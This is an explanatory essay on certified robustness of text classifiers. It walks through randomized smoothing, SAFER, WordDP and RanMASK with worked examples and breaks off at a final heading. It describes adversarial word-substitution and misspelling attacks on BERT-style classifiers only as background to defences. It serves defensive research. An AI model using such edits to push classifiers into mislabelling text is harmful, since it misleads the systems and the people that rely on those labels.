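# What a certified radius counted in edited words means for text

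## What a certified radius for a text classifier says

A text classifier is a program that assigns pieces of writing labels from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate mail, or praise or complaint. Most are neural networks, and small changes in wording can change their answers. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give the example "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", which a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled positive. The classifier labelled the sentence negative when "expend" replaced "spend", and also when a zero replaced the "o" in "worthwhile". Changes like these are called adversarial edits. An attacker, usually a search program, picks them so that the classifier mislabels a text that a human reader would still label as before.

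A certificate for a text classifier is a proof that edits of a stated kind and size cannot change the classifier's answer on a given text. The proof covers every text in some set around the input, called the certified set. If that set consists of all texts within some distance of the input, the certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds. A classifier *f* has certified radius *r* at a text *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *r*. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the radius this way and lets the distance measure *D* depend on the task. Most of the difficulty in comparing text radii comes from the choice of *D*.

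The proof is about constancy. A classifier that files a glowing review as negative can have a large certified radius around its wrong answer.

### A proof compared with a failed attack

The older way to assess a defence is to attack it and measure the accuracy that remains. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran one published synonym-swapping attack against an ordinary BERT classifier of film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. They then built a classifier that labelled 87.35% of the reviews correctly with a certificate. A better attack could push the 20.1% lower, but no attack that keeps to the same synonym lists can push the second classifier's accuracy below 87.35% (subject to a small probability of error in the certification, explained below).

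When attack tests err, they make a classifier look more robust than it is, sometimes only because an attack ran out of time. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failed attack. On a dataset of news articles averaging 385 words, an attack named Clare timed out on every article against both defended classifiers, so their measured accuracy stayed at the clean-text levels of 93.2% and 91.2%. The test doesn't show whether Clare would have succeeded with an hour per article. New attacks have also quickly broken defences that looked sound. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that attackers had broken six of nine defences from papers accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference before the conference opened.

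Certificates can underestimate robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for image classifiers, an attack gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that withstand every allowed change, while a certificate gives a lower bound that is often far too low. A certifier may fail to complete a proof even when no harmful edit exists, so a radius of 2 does not mean that three edits would flip the answer.

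### From random copies to a radius

Two example texts will illustrate the procedure. One is a 40-word news item that a classifier must label as world, sports, business or science. The other is a 230-word film review that a classifier must label as positive or negative. Their lengths are close to the averages in two standard datasets, 37.8 words in AG-News and 231.2 in IMDB.

The obvious proof would be to run the classifier on every text in the certified set. Give each word of the news item just two permitted alternatives, though, and there are 3⁴⁰ versions of it, about 12 billion billion. Most text certificates get round this with randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out for images in the form that later authors adapted. For the news item it could go like this:

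1. Make several thousand random copies of the text. Suppose each copy hides 36 of the 40 words, chosen at random, behind blanks.
2. Have an ordinary model, the base classifier, label each copy. Its developers will have trained it on damaged texts of the same sort, since it would otherwise do badly on them. The most frequent label is the answer of the smoothed classifier.
3. Put a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share. If 4,050 of 5,000 copies come out as sports, the observed share is 81%, but another 5,000 copies would give a slightly different figure. A standard calculation for repeated yes-or-no draws gives, with 95% confidence, a true share of at least about 80%.
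4. Work out how far an attacker could drag that share down with one edit, two edits, three, and stop before it could reach one half.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the second step with a small example. They hide two of the five words in "I truly like this movie" at a time, and the classifier labels three of the resulting copies positive, one negative and one neutral. Positive wins the vote, so it is the smoothed answer.

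The fourth step contains the proof. Suppose an attacker changes one word of the news item. Each copy shows only four words, so the changed word is visible in 10% of copies, and the other 90% are the same as they would be for the original text. Even if every copy that shows the new word switches its vote, the share for sports drops by at most 10 percentage points. With two changed words, at least one is visible in 19% of copies; with three, 28%; and with four, 36%. If sports starts with 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 52% after three changes and still wins. Four changes could reduce its share to 44%, which no longer guarantees a win, so the certified radius is 3.

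The proof doesn't require inspecting the base classifier, which can be a network of any size. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, applies the same scheme to large language models. But the radius depends on how many copies the certifier can run. With 81 votes out of 100, the same share as before, the lower bound falls to roughly 73% and the radius to 2. Even if all *n* copies agree, the lower bound can't exceed α^(1/*n*), where α is the permitted chance of error. For 5,000 copies and α = 0.05 that limit is 99.94%, so with 36 words hidden the news item's radius could be at most 6.

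A certificate can cover edits that differ from the random changes used to make the copies. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues make copies only by deleting elements, yet their certificates also cover insertions and substitutions. This works because two nearby texts yield largely the same copies. If an attacker inserts a word and a random deletion removes it, the resulting copy is one the original text could also have produced.

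The certificate describes an ideal smoothed classifier that uses the exact vote shares, whereas a deployed one votes on a finite sample and can abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius may be able to force abstentions by pushing the vote near a tie. The proof rules out a stable wrong answer within that radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployed classifier will give an answer.

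### Ways to measure how far a text has moved

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. For example, "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" are at Hamming distance 2. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, which is also 2 in this example.

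Edit distance and Hamming distance differ as soon as the length of the text changes. Adding "Honestly" to the front gives an edit distance of 1, but it moves every original word one position later. All five original positions now hold a different word, and Hamming distance is undefined because there is a sixth word with nothing to compare it to. A certificate that counts substitutions therefore does not cover this text at any radius, as Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED*.

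Counting characters instead of words gives different figures again:

| Edited version of "I really like the movie" | Hamming distance in words | Edit distance in words | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I rea1ly like the movie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I truly like the movie | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| I like the movie | undefined | 1 | 7 |
| Honestly I really like the movie | undefined | 1 | 9 |

Some certificates cover only replacements from a synonym set, a fixed list of words that an attacker may substitute for a given word. The set for "really" might contain "really", "truly" and "genuinely". The certificate would then not cover replacing "really" with "hardly", even though that also changes only one word.

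Others measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. If "really" were (0.7, 0.2) and "truly" were (0.6, 0.3), the straight-line distance between them would be about 0.14. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. As *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) observes, words are strings with no numerical relation to one another, so a model has to turn them into numbers before we can calculate this kind of distance.

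Certified accuracy is the share of texts in a test set that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a stated radius. Suppose a classifier labels "I really like the movie" correctly with radius 1, labels two other sentences correctly with radii 2 and 3, and mislabels two more. Its certified accuracy is 60% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3. The median certified radius, which is the largest radius that at least half of the texts reach, is 1, because the two errors rank below radius 0.

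### What has to come with the number

"Certified radius 5" is incomplete, first because it leaves out whether the attacker may only replace words or may also insert, delete and reorder them. In *CERT-ED*, the same vote can give a different radius depending on which operations are allowed, because some disturb the random copies more than others.

The certified set also depends on which words may replace the original ones. Suppose the news item has a radius of 1 for substitutions. If each word has ten permitted synonyms, the set contains 401 texts, counting the original. If the replacement can be any entry in a 50,265-word vocabulary, the size Huang and colleagues assume in *CERT-ED*, the set contains 2,010,561. Short synonym lists make a proof easier, but using them means assuming that the attacker uses the defender's lists. Zeng and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, because one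 common attack draws on up to 50 neighbours for each word and another uses BERT to generate replacements as it runs.

The unit of counting matters just as much. *RS-Del* reports 91% certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128, but its inputs are computer programs and the unit is a byte, so that distance is not directly comparable to a radius of 5 words. The same method can also count whole machine instructions. For text, the unit may be a character, a word or a token (one of the word pieces into which a language model splits its input). Counting words also requires a rule for where words end. *CERT-ED* splits text at spaces to define the attacker's edits, but the model may split the same text quite differently.

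Certificates differ in how they combine several changes into one distance. They may count changed positions, use the length of the shortest sequence of edits, divide the number of changes by the length of the text, or combine differences between embeddings. When the count is divided by length, five changed words are 12.5% of the news item and 2.2% of the film review. With embeddings, the distance also depends on which words changed and on the model that produced the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues use different distances for different operations, so even within their framework a radius for insertions is on a different scale from a radius for deletions.

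Finally, a certificate from smoothing is probabilistic. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, separate probabilistic certificates, which have a small chance of being wrong that is fixed in advance, from deterministic ones, which are never wrong. Zeng and colleagues and the experiments in *CERT-ED* set the confidence at 95%, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% for images, with 100,000 copies each. The remaining 5% is the chance that an unlucky draw of copies produced a radius that is too large, not the share of texts inside the radius that flip the answer. If the radius is not too large, no text inside it flips the answer. Over 1,000 test texts, a 5% allowance permits up to 50 false certificates on average.

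### Why image radii are easier to compare

An image is a grid of numbers, so two images of the same size can be subtracted pixel by pixel. Researchers reduce the differences to one number, called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Anyone who knows the pixel scale can work out what an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 means. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it allows a change of 255 steps (the full range) in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of a thousand pixels.

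Once papers shared a unit, they also came to share test points. *RobustBench* fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and gathered more than 120 evaluations of image classifiers. Those evaluations used attacks, but papers on certificates also test at common radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255, also on CIFAR-10. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its certified accuracy with that of earlier methods at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) can report 44.3% at radius 0.75 as a gain of 5.2 to 18.2 percentage points over its predecessors.

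The usual budgets for images are small enough that the correct label should survive any change within them, whereas a single "not" can reverse a review. Even for images, a radius in ℓ2 does not translate directly into one in ℓ∞, and neither norm captures everything a viewer would overlook. Text also cannot use the pixel norms, which Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, judge incompatible with discrete sequences of varying length. When Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter that reads a picture and a caption together, they state two budgets, a number of changed tokens and an ℓ2 distance in pixels. They also show that separate certificates for the picture and the caption do not in general combine into a certificate for the pair.

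## SAFER: a guarantee over lists of synonyms

SAFER, the method Ye and colleagues used to certify film reviews, gives a certificate that covers every text an attacker can make by swapping words for synonyms on fixed lists. The published experiments use no radius, so the certificate holds whether the attacker swaps one word or all of them. The strength of this guarantee depends on the lists.

### Two lists for each word

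Ye and colleagues build each word's synonym set from GloVe, a published collection of word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often put antonyms near each other, because words like "good" and "bad" turn up in similar sentences. Ye and colleagues therefore use a "counter-fitted" version, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. Two words count as synonyms if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Each word also belongs to its own set, since the attacker may leave the word unchanged.

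SAFER draws the replacement words for its random copies from a second, usually larger list called the perturbation set, which is built by following chains of synonyms. Suppose "quick" is on the synonym list for "fast", and "brisk" is on the list for "quick". If the similarity between "fast" and "brisk" is below 0.8, an attacker may not replace "fast" with "brisk", but "brisk" can still enter the perturbation set of "fast" because "quick" connects them. SAFER keeps the 100 connected words most similar to the original, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

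The limit of 100 matters because a chain of synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, linked similar lists for a 50,000-word vocabulary and found 19,122 words in a single connected group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### From overlapping lists to a certificate

To make one copy of a text, SAFER replaces every word with a random draw from its perturbation set, in which each entry is equally likely. If an attacker replaces a word with a listed synonym, and the perturbation sets of the two words share 90 of their 100 entries, then the two words have 90% of their draws in common. For each word, SAFER finds *q*, the smallest such share across all its listed synonyms. Because SAFER draws each position independently, the shares multiply. If the attacker may change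 at most *R* words, the fraction of random copies that the original and edited texts have in common is at least the product of the *R* smallest values of *q*.

The base classifier could behave quite differently on the remaining copies. Their share is at most

*Q* = 1 − *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ᵣ,

so the edit can take at most *Q* from the leading label's vote share and add at most *Q* to the runner-up's. SAFER therefore certifies a text if the winner is correct and leads by more than 2*Q*. Ye and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound on *Q* without looking inside the model, since for any pair of vote shares some classifier would actually suffer the worst case.

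The theorem includes a cap, *R*, on the number of substitutions. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues set *R* to the length of the text, which removes the cap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the 40-word news item "striker" has an overlap of 0.8, "beat" and "late" have 0.9 each, and the other 37 words have 1. A word with an overlap of 1 can still have synonyms. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the random copies. With no cap, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, so *Q* is 35.2 percentage points and the winner needs a lead of more than 70.4 points.

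| Vote for sports and runner-up | Lead | Lead needed, any number of swaps | Lead needed, at most two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5% | 85 points | 70.4 points: certified | 56 points: certified |
| 80% and 12% | 68 points | 70.4 points: not certified | 56 points: certified |

These requirements apply when the vote shares are known exactly. With 5,000 copies, four labels and the 1% error allowance that Ye and colleagues use, their formula adds 4.9 points to the required lead, which changes none of the four results. The second row shows a case that the experiments leave out, in which a text that fails without a cap on swaps can still be certified for two. A certifier could turn SAFER's yes or no into a radius by raising *R* one step at a time.

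### Forty listed words, or one unlisted

Without a cap, the certified set is every combination of listed synonyms, so the number of texts multiplies with each word. In the first row of the table, the attacker may change all 40 words of the news item at once, provided each has a listed synonym, and the prediction is still sports. Calling this a radius of 40 would be misleading, because the certificate no longer applies if the attacker replaces only "late" with "belated" and "belated" is not in the synonym set. The overlap *q* is a minimum over listed synonyms only, and an unlisted word's perturbation set may share nothing with the original word's. In that case the product is zero and *Q* is 100 points.

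For the same reason, the certificate does not cover misspellings, insertions, deletions or changes of word order. It also does not cover a second swap at the same position if the new word is not on the original word's list. Jia and colleagues impose this rule in their own lists because an earlier attack could replace a word repeatedly and drift away from its meaning.

SAFER treats all the synonyms in a list alike, from near-perfect to borderline, whereas Zhang and colleagues rank them and count a closer synonym as a smaller change.

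### What the accuracy figures cover

On IMDB, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network (CNN), a fairly small type of model, and 87.35% with BERT, as mentioned earlier. On Amazon reviews with five labels, it certified 24.92%. The test samples were 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews. Both tests used a synonym threshold of 0.8, perturbation sets of up to 100 words and no limit on the number of swaps.

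Ye and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation sets for the CNN on IMDB:

| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The attacker's synonym lists are the same in every row of this table, and only the noise changes. Larger noise sets overlap more, so the certificate loses less of the vote, but if the sets are too large, the copies become so garbled that the base classifier can't label them.

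Changing the synonym sets, by contrast, changes the claim itself. Suppose "striker" has an overlap of only 0.8 because of one distant synonym. A defender who raises the similarity threshold may drop that synonym and bring the overlap up to 0.95, for example. If the perturbation sets stay the same, the required lead falls from 70.4 points to 46.1, and the text with the 68-point lead now passes. Certified accuracy rises with the same classifier, but the guarantee covers fewer substitutions. Ye and colleagues report no such experiment, so we can't tell how far the 81.16% depends on the 0.8 similarity threshold.

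### Bounding the network's outputs

Jia and colleagues had already certified the same kind of set a year earlier, using interval bound propagation. This method replaces each word's embedding with a box just large enough to hold the embeddings of the word and all its permitted substitutes, then works out the range of values that each layer of the network could produce from inputs in those boxes. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case at the final layer, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. The method doesn't sample random copies, so its guarantee is deterministic, unlike SAFER's.

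The method computes a wider range of outputs than the words actually produce. With the embeddings used earlier, (0.7, 0.2) for "really" and (0.6, 0.3) for "truly", a layer that computes twice the first number plus three times the second gives 2.0 for "really" and 2.1 for "truly". The box around the two embeddings also contains points that belong to no word, such as (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), so the computed range is 1.8 to 2.3. The extra width tends to grow from layer to layer, and Zeng and colleagues note that the method is hard to scale to networks as large as BERT.

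Jia and colleagues keep the ranges narrow by training the network to minimise the worst-case error. They could certify 0.1% of IMDB reviews for an ordinarily trained CNN and 74.2% for their specially trained one, though its accuracy on unaltered reviews was lower, at 81% compared with 89%. A search for harmful substitutions in the same 1,000 reviews left 75.0% correctly classified. So for this model and these lists, between 74.2% and 75.0% of the reviews stay correctly classified under every combination of substitutions, which is unusually precise for a text certificate.

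The lists differ slightly from SAFER's. Each word has at most eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours within a distance limit in the counter-fitted space. A language model then removes any that would make the surrounding words much less probable, so the permitted substitutes depend on the sentence. When Ye and colleagues reran the method for comparison, it certified 79.74% of IMDB reviews, 5.5 points more than in the original paper. The test samples also differed, so the lists may not account for the whole gap. The fair comparison for SAFER's 81.16% with a CNN is the rerun's 79.74%, not the original 74.2%.

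Jia and colleagues also delete words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from IMDB reviews before passing the reviews to the network. These words have no substitutes, so training for certified accuracy favors networks that base their answers on them. Jia and colleagues call this a valid way to get a high score but not a valid robustness strategy in general.

Newer work keeps this kind of set. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines robustness over all combinations of each word's nearest neighbours. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud do the same in *S-GBT* (2026), allowing eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. Their method limits how steeply a network's output can change with its input, and how sharply that slope can change. They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of questions from Yahoo. This is the share of texts still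 classified correctly after one particular attack, counted only among texts the model got right beforehand, so it is not certified accuracy in the sense used here. The model classified 63.3% of the unaltered test set correctly, so the figure corresponds to roughly 57% of all texts.

### WordDP: a number of swaps within the lists

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, also use synonym lists but again cap the number of replaced words. Their method, WordDP, is meant to certify that a text keeps its label when an attacker replaces at most *L* words with listed synonyms. *L* is a radius in Hamming distance that covers only substitutions from the lists.

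The proof draws on differential privacy, a way of randomising the answers to database queries so that they reveal very little about any single record. WordDP treats the text as the database and each word as a record. It makes copies with up to *L* swaps and averages the base classifier's scores, giving more weight to copies whose scores are close to those of the input. If the averaging satisfies the privacy condition with parameter ε, a permitted edit can raise or lower a label's average score by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The leading label is therefore safe if its score is more than *e*^(2ε) times the runner-up's, which is 2.7 times for ε = 0.5 and 20 times for ε = 1.5. At around ε = 1.5, almost no IMDB review met this condition.

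The tests included *L* = 20 and *L* = 40. On AG-News, Wang and colleagues mostly found that more texts passed with a larger *L*, even though it covers more edits. They attribute this to the extra randomness that a larger *L* puts into the copies. The cap therefore changes the classifier as well as the claim, so results for 20 and 40 swaps describe two different smoothed classifiers.

The certificate is also doubtful when the cap is below the length of the text. The privacy argument requires copies of the original and of the edited text to come from the same pool. Without a cap they do, because Wang and colleagues assume that all the words in a synonym set share that set. With a cap of 20, a copy 20 swaps away from the edited text can be 40 swaps away from the original, so it could never be a copy of the original. Their privacy proof bounds the weights of the copies but does not address this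 mismatch.

One of their results is consistent with the doubt but doesn't settle it. They attacked AG-News texts with at most *L* swaps and looked only at those whose originals WordDP had certified. At best, the classifier labelled 71.9% of the attacked versions correctly, compared with close to 100% of unattacked texts. The attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so the failures may come from words that were not on WordDP's lists. WordDP's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 6 seconds to certify an IMDB review, while SAFER took 230.

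### Whether a defender can know the attacker's list

All these certificates depend on the attacker picking from the defender's lists, an assumption that Zeng and colleagues call unrealistic. A longer list might cover an attack that draws on 50 neighbours for each word, but it would mean smaller overlaps and fewer certificates. A fixed list seems much less likely to cover replacements that BERT generates during the attack.

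In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much the assumption helps in practice. They trained SAFER on AG-News twice, once with the attacker's synonym lists, which were built from counter-fitted embeddings, and once with lists built from ordinary GloVe embeddings. Under TextFooler, a widely used synonym-swapping attack, accuracy was 46.6% with the attacker's lists and 31.8% with the GloVe lists. Under a second attack, it was 55.4% and 41.2%. Two uncertified defences that also rely on synonym lists lost 11 to 16 points under TextFooler from the same change. Li and colleagues recommend denying the defender access to the attacker's lists in future comparisons.

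The drop of about 15 points shows that robustness learned on one list carries over only partly to another, even when both come from versions of the same embeddings. These figures don't refute SAFER's certificate, because Li and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, so they attacked a somewhat different classifier from the one in the theorem.

The reply to the objection is that the lists do more than make the proof easier. A certificate should cover edits that leave the correct label unchanged, and an attacker free to use any word could turn "I love this film" into "I hate this film", which should change the classifier's answer. Jia and colleagues chose their substitutes so that the altered text would probably be grammatical and keep its label. They point out that people had judged texts altered under very similar rules to have the same label as the originals.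 On this view, the defender uses the list to define which edits count as harmless, not to guess which words an attacker will use.

This definition is rough. Some listed swaps are poor. Jia and colleagues print altered reviews in which "beautiful movie" becomes "handsome movie" and "the worst writing" becomes "the toughest writing". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that the candidates counter-fitted embeddings yield for "sets" include "betting", "gambling" and "toys". Other swaps work only in some contexts. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that "similar" can be a synonym of "like", but not where "like" is a verb. SAFER uses the same list for a word in every sentence, without the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues apply, so its certified sets are bound to include some nonsense.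 This makes certificates harder to obtain but is mostly harmless, since a proof that also covers nonsense still covers the sensible texts. It does harm when a listed swap changes the correct label, because the certificate then guarantees a wrong answer.

Omissions from the lists are the bigger problem for the reply. A human reader understands "w0rthwhile" as "worthwhile", but no list of dictionary synonyms contains it. The lists also omit a suitable synonym that scores 0.79. An attacker can use such words without changing the meaning, so even if every listed swap were harmless, the certificate would cover only some of the harmless edits. Ye and colleagues leave attacks from outside the list to future work. They suggest a naive fix, adding a token that stands for any unknown word to every synonym set, but did not test it.

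## RanMASK: a count of changed words and a share of the text

SAFER's guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker replaces "late" with a word that isn't on its list. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a longer version in 2023, doesn't use lists. Its radius is a Hamming distance in words. It certifies that the prediction stays the same when an attacker replaces up to that many words with anything, including synonyms, antonyms, misspellings like "w0rthwhile" and random strings. The longer version also requires edits to preserve the meaning, but the proof doesn't use this requirement.

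### How many copies show a changed word

RanMASK adapts a method from image classification. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) blanked out all but a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy of an image and took a majority vote. RanMASK does the same with words, as in the first section's example, and fills each gap with the marker used for blanks in the original training of BERT and similar models. Explicit blanks help because the base classifier can tell which pixels are genuine. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 changed pixels, while a method from the same year that filled the gaps with random pixel values reached 4.

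Suppose a text has *h* words and each copy shows *k* of them. There are C(*h*, *k*) possible copies, where C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *h*. If an attacker changes *d* words, C(*h* − *d*, *k*) of the copies show none of the changed words. The remaining copies, as a share of the total, are

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*).

Let *p* be the winning label's share of the vote on the original text, or in practice the lower confidence bound on that share. As before, the attacker can lower the winner's share by at most Δ, so the certified radius is the largest *d* that satisfies Levine and Feizi's condition, *p* − Δ > 0.5.

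The 40-word news item has 91,390 possible copies with four words showing. If an attacker changes five words, 52,360 copies show none of them, so Δ is 0.427 and the winner needs more than 92.7% of the vote. Six changes require about 99.3%. With seven, more than half of the copies show a changed word, and the winner's share *p* would have to exceed 1.05, which is impossible for any classifier because a share can't exceed 1.

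The vote share usually comes from a sample of copies, but for a text as short as the news item, every copy could be labelled. Zeng and colleagues call an exact count infeasible and give the example of a 20-word text with five words hidden, which they calculate has 1,860,480 copies. That figure counts every order in which the five words could be picked, and there are only 15,504 different copies. Labelling all 91,390 copies of the news item would take about 18 times as long as labelling the 5,000 that RanMASK samples, and it would remove the 5% allowance for an unlucky draw. A full count is infeasible for the 230-word review with 23 words showing.

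The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this for deletions but suggest that insertions could in theory be covered by adding a blank to the original text wherever the attacker added a word. But the certificate would then apply to the padded text, whose copies may get different votes from the original's, and the defender would have to know where to add the blanks.

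### The ceiling set by the masking rate

The seven-word failure doesn't depend on the news item or on the classifier. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a certificate for *d* words requires Δ to be below one half. In other words, more than half of the copies must hide all the changed words. Each changed word is hidden in a share of copies equal to the masking rate ρ, and for *d* words the share is close to ρ multiplied by itself *d* times. So *d* has to satisfy ρ^*d* > 0.5, or

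*d* < ln 0.5 / ln ρ.

The length of the text has dropped out. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a variant that hides each token independently, and there the relation is exact: the winner keeps at least *p* − (1 − ρ^*d*). (They write β for the masking rate, which is unrelated to the β discussed below.) RanMASK hides a fixed number of words instead, so its ceiling is slightly lower in short texts and shifts a little with rounding:

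| Masking rate | ln 0.5 / ln ρ | Highest possible radius, 40-word news item | Highest possible radius, 230-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 11 | 12 or 13 |

The last entry depends on whether the 11.5 words that should remain visible are rounded up or down.

Six changed words are 15% of the news item and 2.6% of the review. The vote needed for a radius of 6 is slightly lower for the review, at about 97.2% compared with 99.3% for the news item. But even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius of 7 for the review at this masking rate.

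Hiding more words raises the ceiling on the certified radius but leaves the base classifier with less text to use. Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST show both effects. When they reduced the number of visible pixels from 100 to 45 out of 784, the median radius rose from 4 to 8 and accuracy fell from 98.75% to 96.72%. With only five pixels visible, accuracy fell to 32%, and there was no median radius because more than half of the images were misclassified.

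### β and the positions an attacker chooses

Zeng and colleagues refine Levine and Feizi's condition. Some of the copies that show a changed word already voted for a rival label, so altering them takes no votes from the winner. Zeng and colleagues therefore define β as the winner's share of the original vote among only the copies that show a changed position. The winner can lose at most βΔ, and the condition becomes *p* − βΔ > 0.5. This is correct as a theorem about one original text and one edited text.

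A certificate has to hold for every edited text, though, and β depends on which positions the attacker changes. A sound version would use the largest β over all possible choices, and there are 658,008 ways to choose five positions in the news item. Zeng and colleagues replace β by *p* instead, which makes the test easier to pass:

| Changed words in the news item | Copies that show one (Δ) | Vote needed with β = 1 | Vote needed with β = *p* |
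|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 55.2% | impossible | impossible |

Using β = *p* instead of β = 1 leaves the maximum radius unchanged, because the two conditions are the same at *p* = 1. At lower values of *p*, the radius for the news item usually grows by one word. The 80% vote that gave a radius of 3 in the first section would now give 4. The gain can be larger when the masking rate is higher. In a long text with 95% of the words hidden, an 80% vote certifies about six changes with β = 1 and about nine with β = *p*.

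To support the replacement, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of positions for each text, made 10,000 masked copies per set, discarded the copies that showed none of the chosen positions, and averaged the winner's share over the rest. The averages matched *p* almost perfectly on both datasets and at every masking rate they tried.

They would have matched for any classifier, even one whose answer depended on only one of the 40 words. A random set of five positions is equally likely to overlap with any four-word copy, so averaging over random sets gives every copy the same weight and produces the ordinary vote share. We therefore can't learn anything from the experiment about β at the positions an attacker would pick.

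Zeng and colleagues also argue that β approaches *p* as the number of changed words grows, which is true once nearly every copy shows a changed word. But a certificate is possible only while Δ is below one half, and in that range β can be anything up to 1, even for a text with a modest *p*.

Attackers don't choose positions at random. They look for the words that matter most to the classifier, and those are the words for which β is likely to be high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the news item has four plainly footballing words, that the base classifier answers "sports" whenever it sees at least one of them, and that it is less sure otherwise. The attacker replaces all four with financial terms:

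| Copies | Share of all copies | Vote on the original | Vote after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at least one of the four words | 35.5% | sports | business |
| Show none of the four | 44.5% | sports | sports |
| Show none of the four | 20.0% | business | business |

Sports' share of the vote falls from 80% to 44.5%, so the smoothed classifier changes its answer. With β = *p*, the test computes 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.355 = 0.516 and wrongly certifies the text for four changes. With β = 1, it computes 0.80 − 0.355 = 0.445, the actual share, and does not certify the text.

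A theorem that predates RanMASK shows that the example is not an isolated case. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, by Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020, not the team that certified synonym lists with boxes), proves that in Levine and Feizi's scheme for images, the condition without β gives the largest radius that can be certified for the top label from the vote shares alone. For any larger number of changes, some base classifier with the same votes would tie or change its answer. Knowing the true β for every choice of positions could justify a larger radius, because it is extra information. Setting β equal to *p* adds no information, so the extra radius can't hold for every base classifier.

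Only a guarantee about averages remains. If an attacker picks *d* positions at random and writes the worst possible words there, the winner keeps at least *p*(1 − Δ) of the vote on average over the choice of positions, but particular choices can still leave it with less than half. This reasonably describes robustness to haphazard damage, but it is weaker than a certificate in the sense used so far, and collecting more copies wouldn't fix that. A user can get the worst-case guarantee by going back to β = 1, which makes the radius somewhat smaller.

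No one seems to have criticized the replacement in print. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, use it in their own certificates. Their method hides words, has a language model fill the gaps, and classifies the refilled copies. They report a masking rate of 30% for their experiments. At that rate the condition can't certify even one changed word, with or without the replacement, because any given word stays visible in 70% of the copies. Chen and colleagues list Zeng and colleagues' random masking among "existing empirical defenses". They also derive a bound for masking that has no such factor, which amounts to a correction, though they don't present it as one. They prove that this bound is the best possible when only *p* is known.

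### Medians above the ceiling

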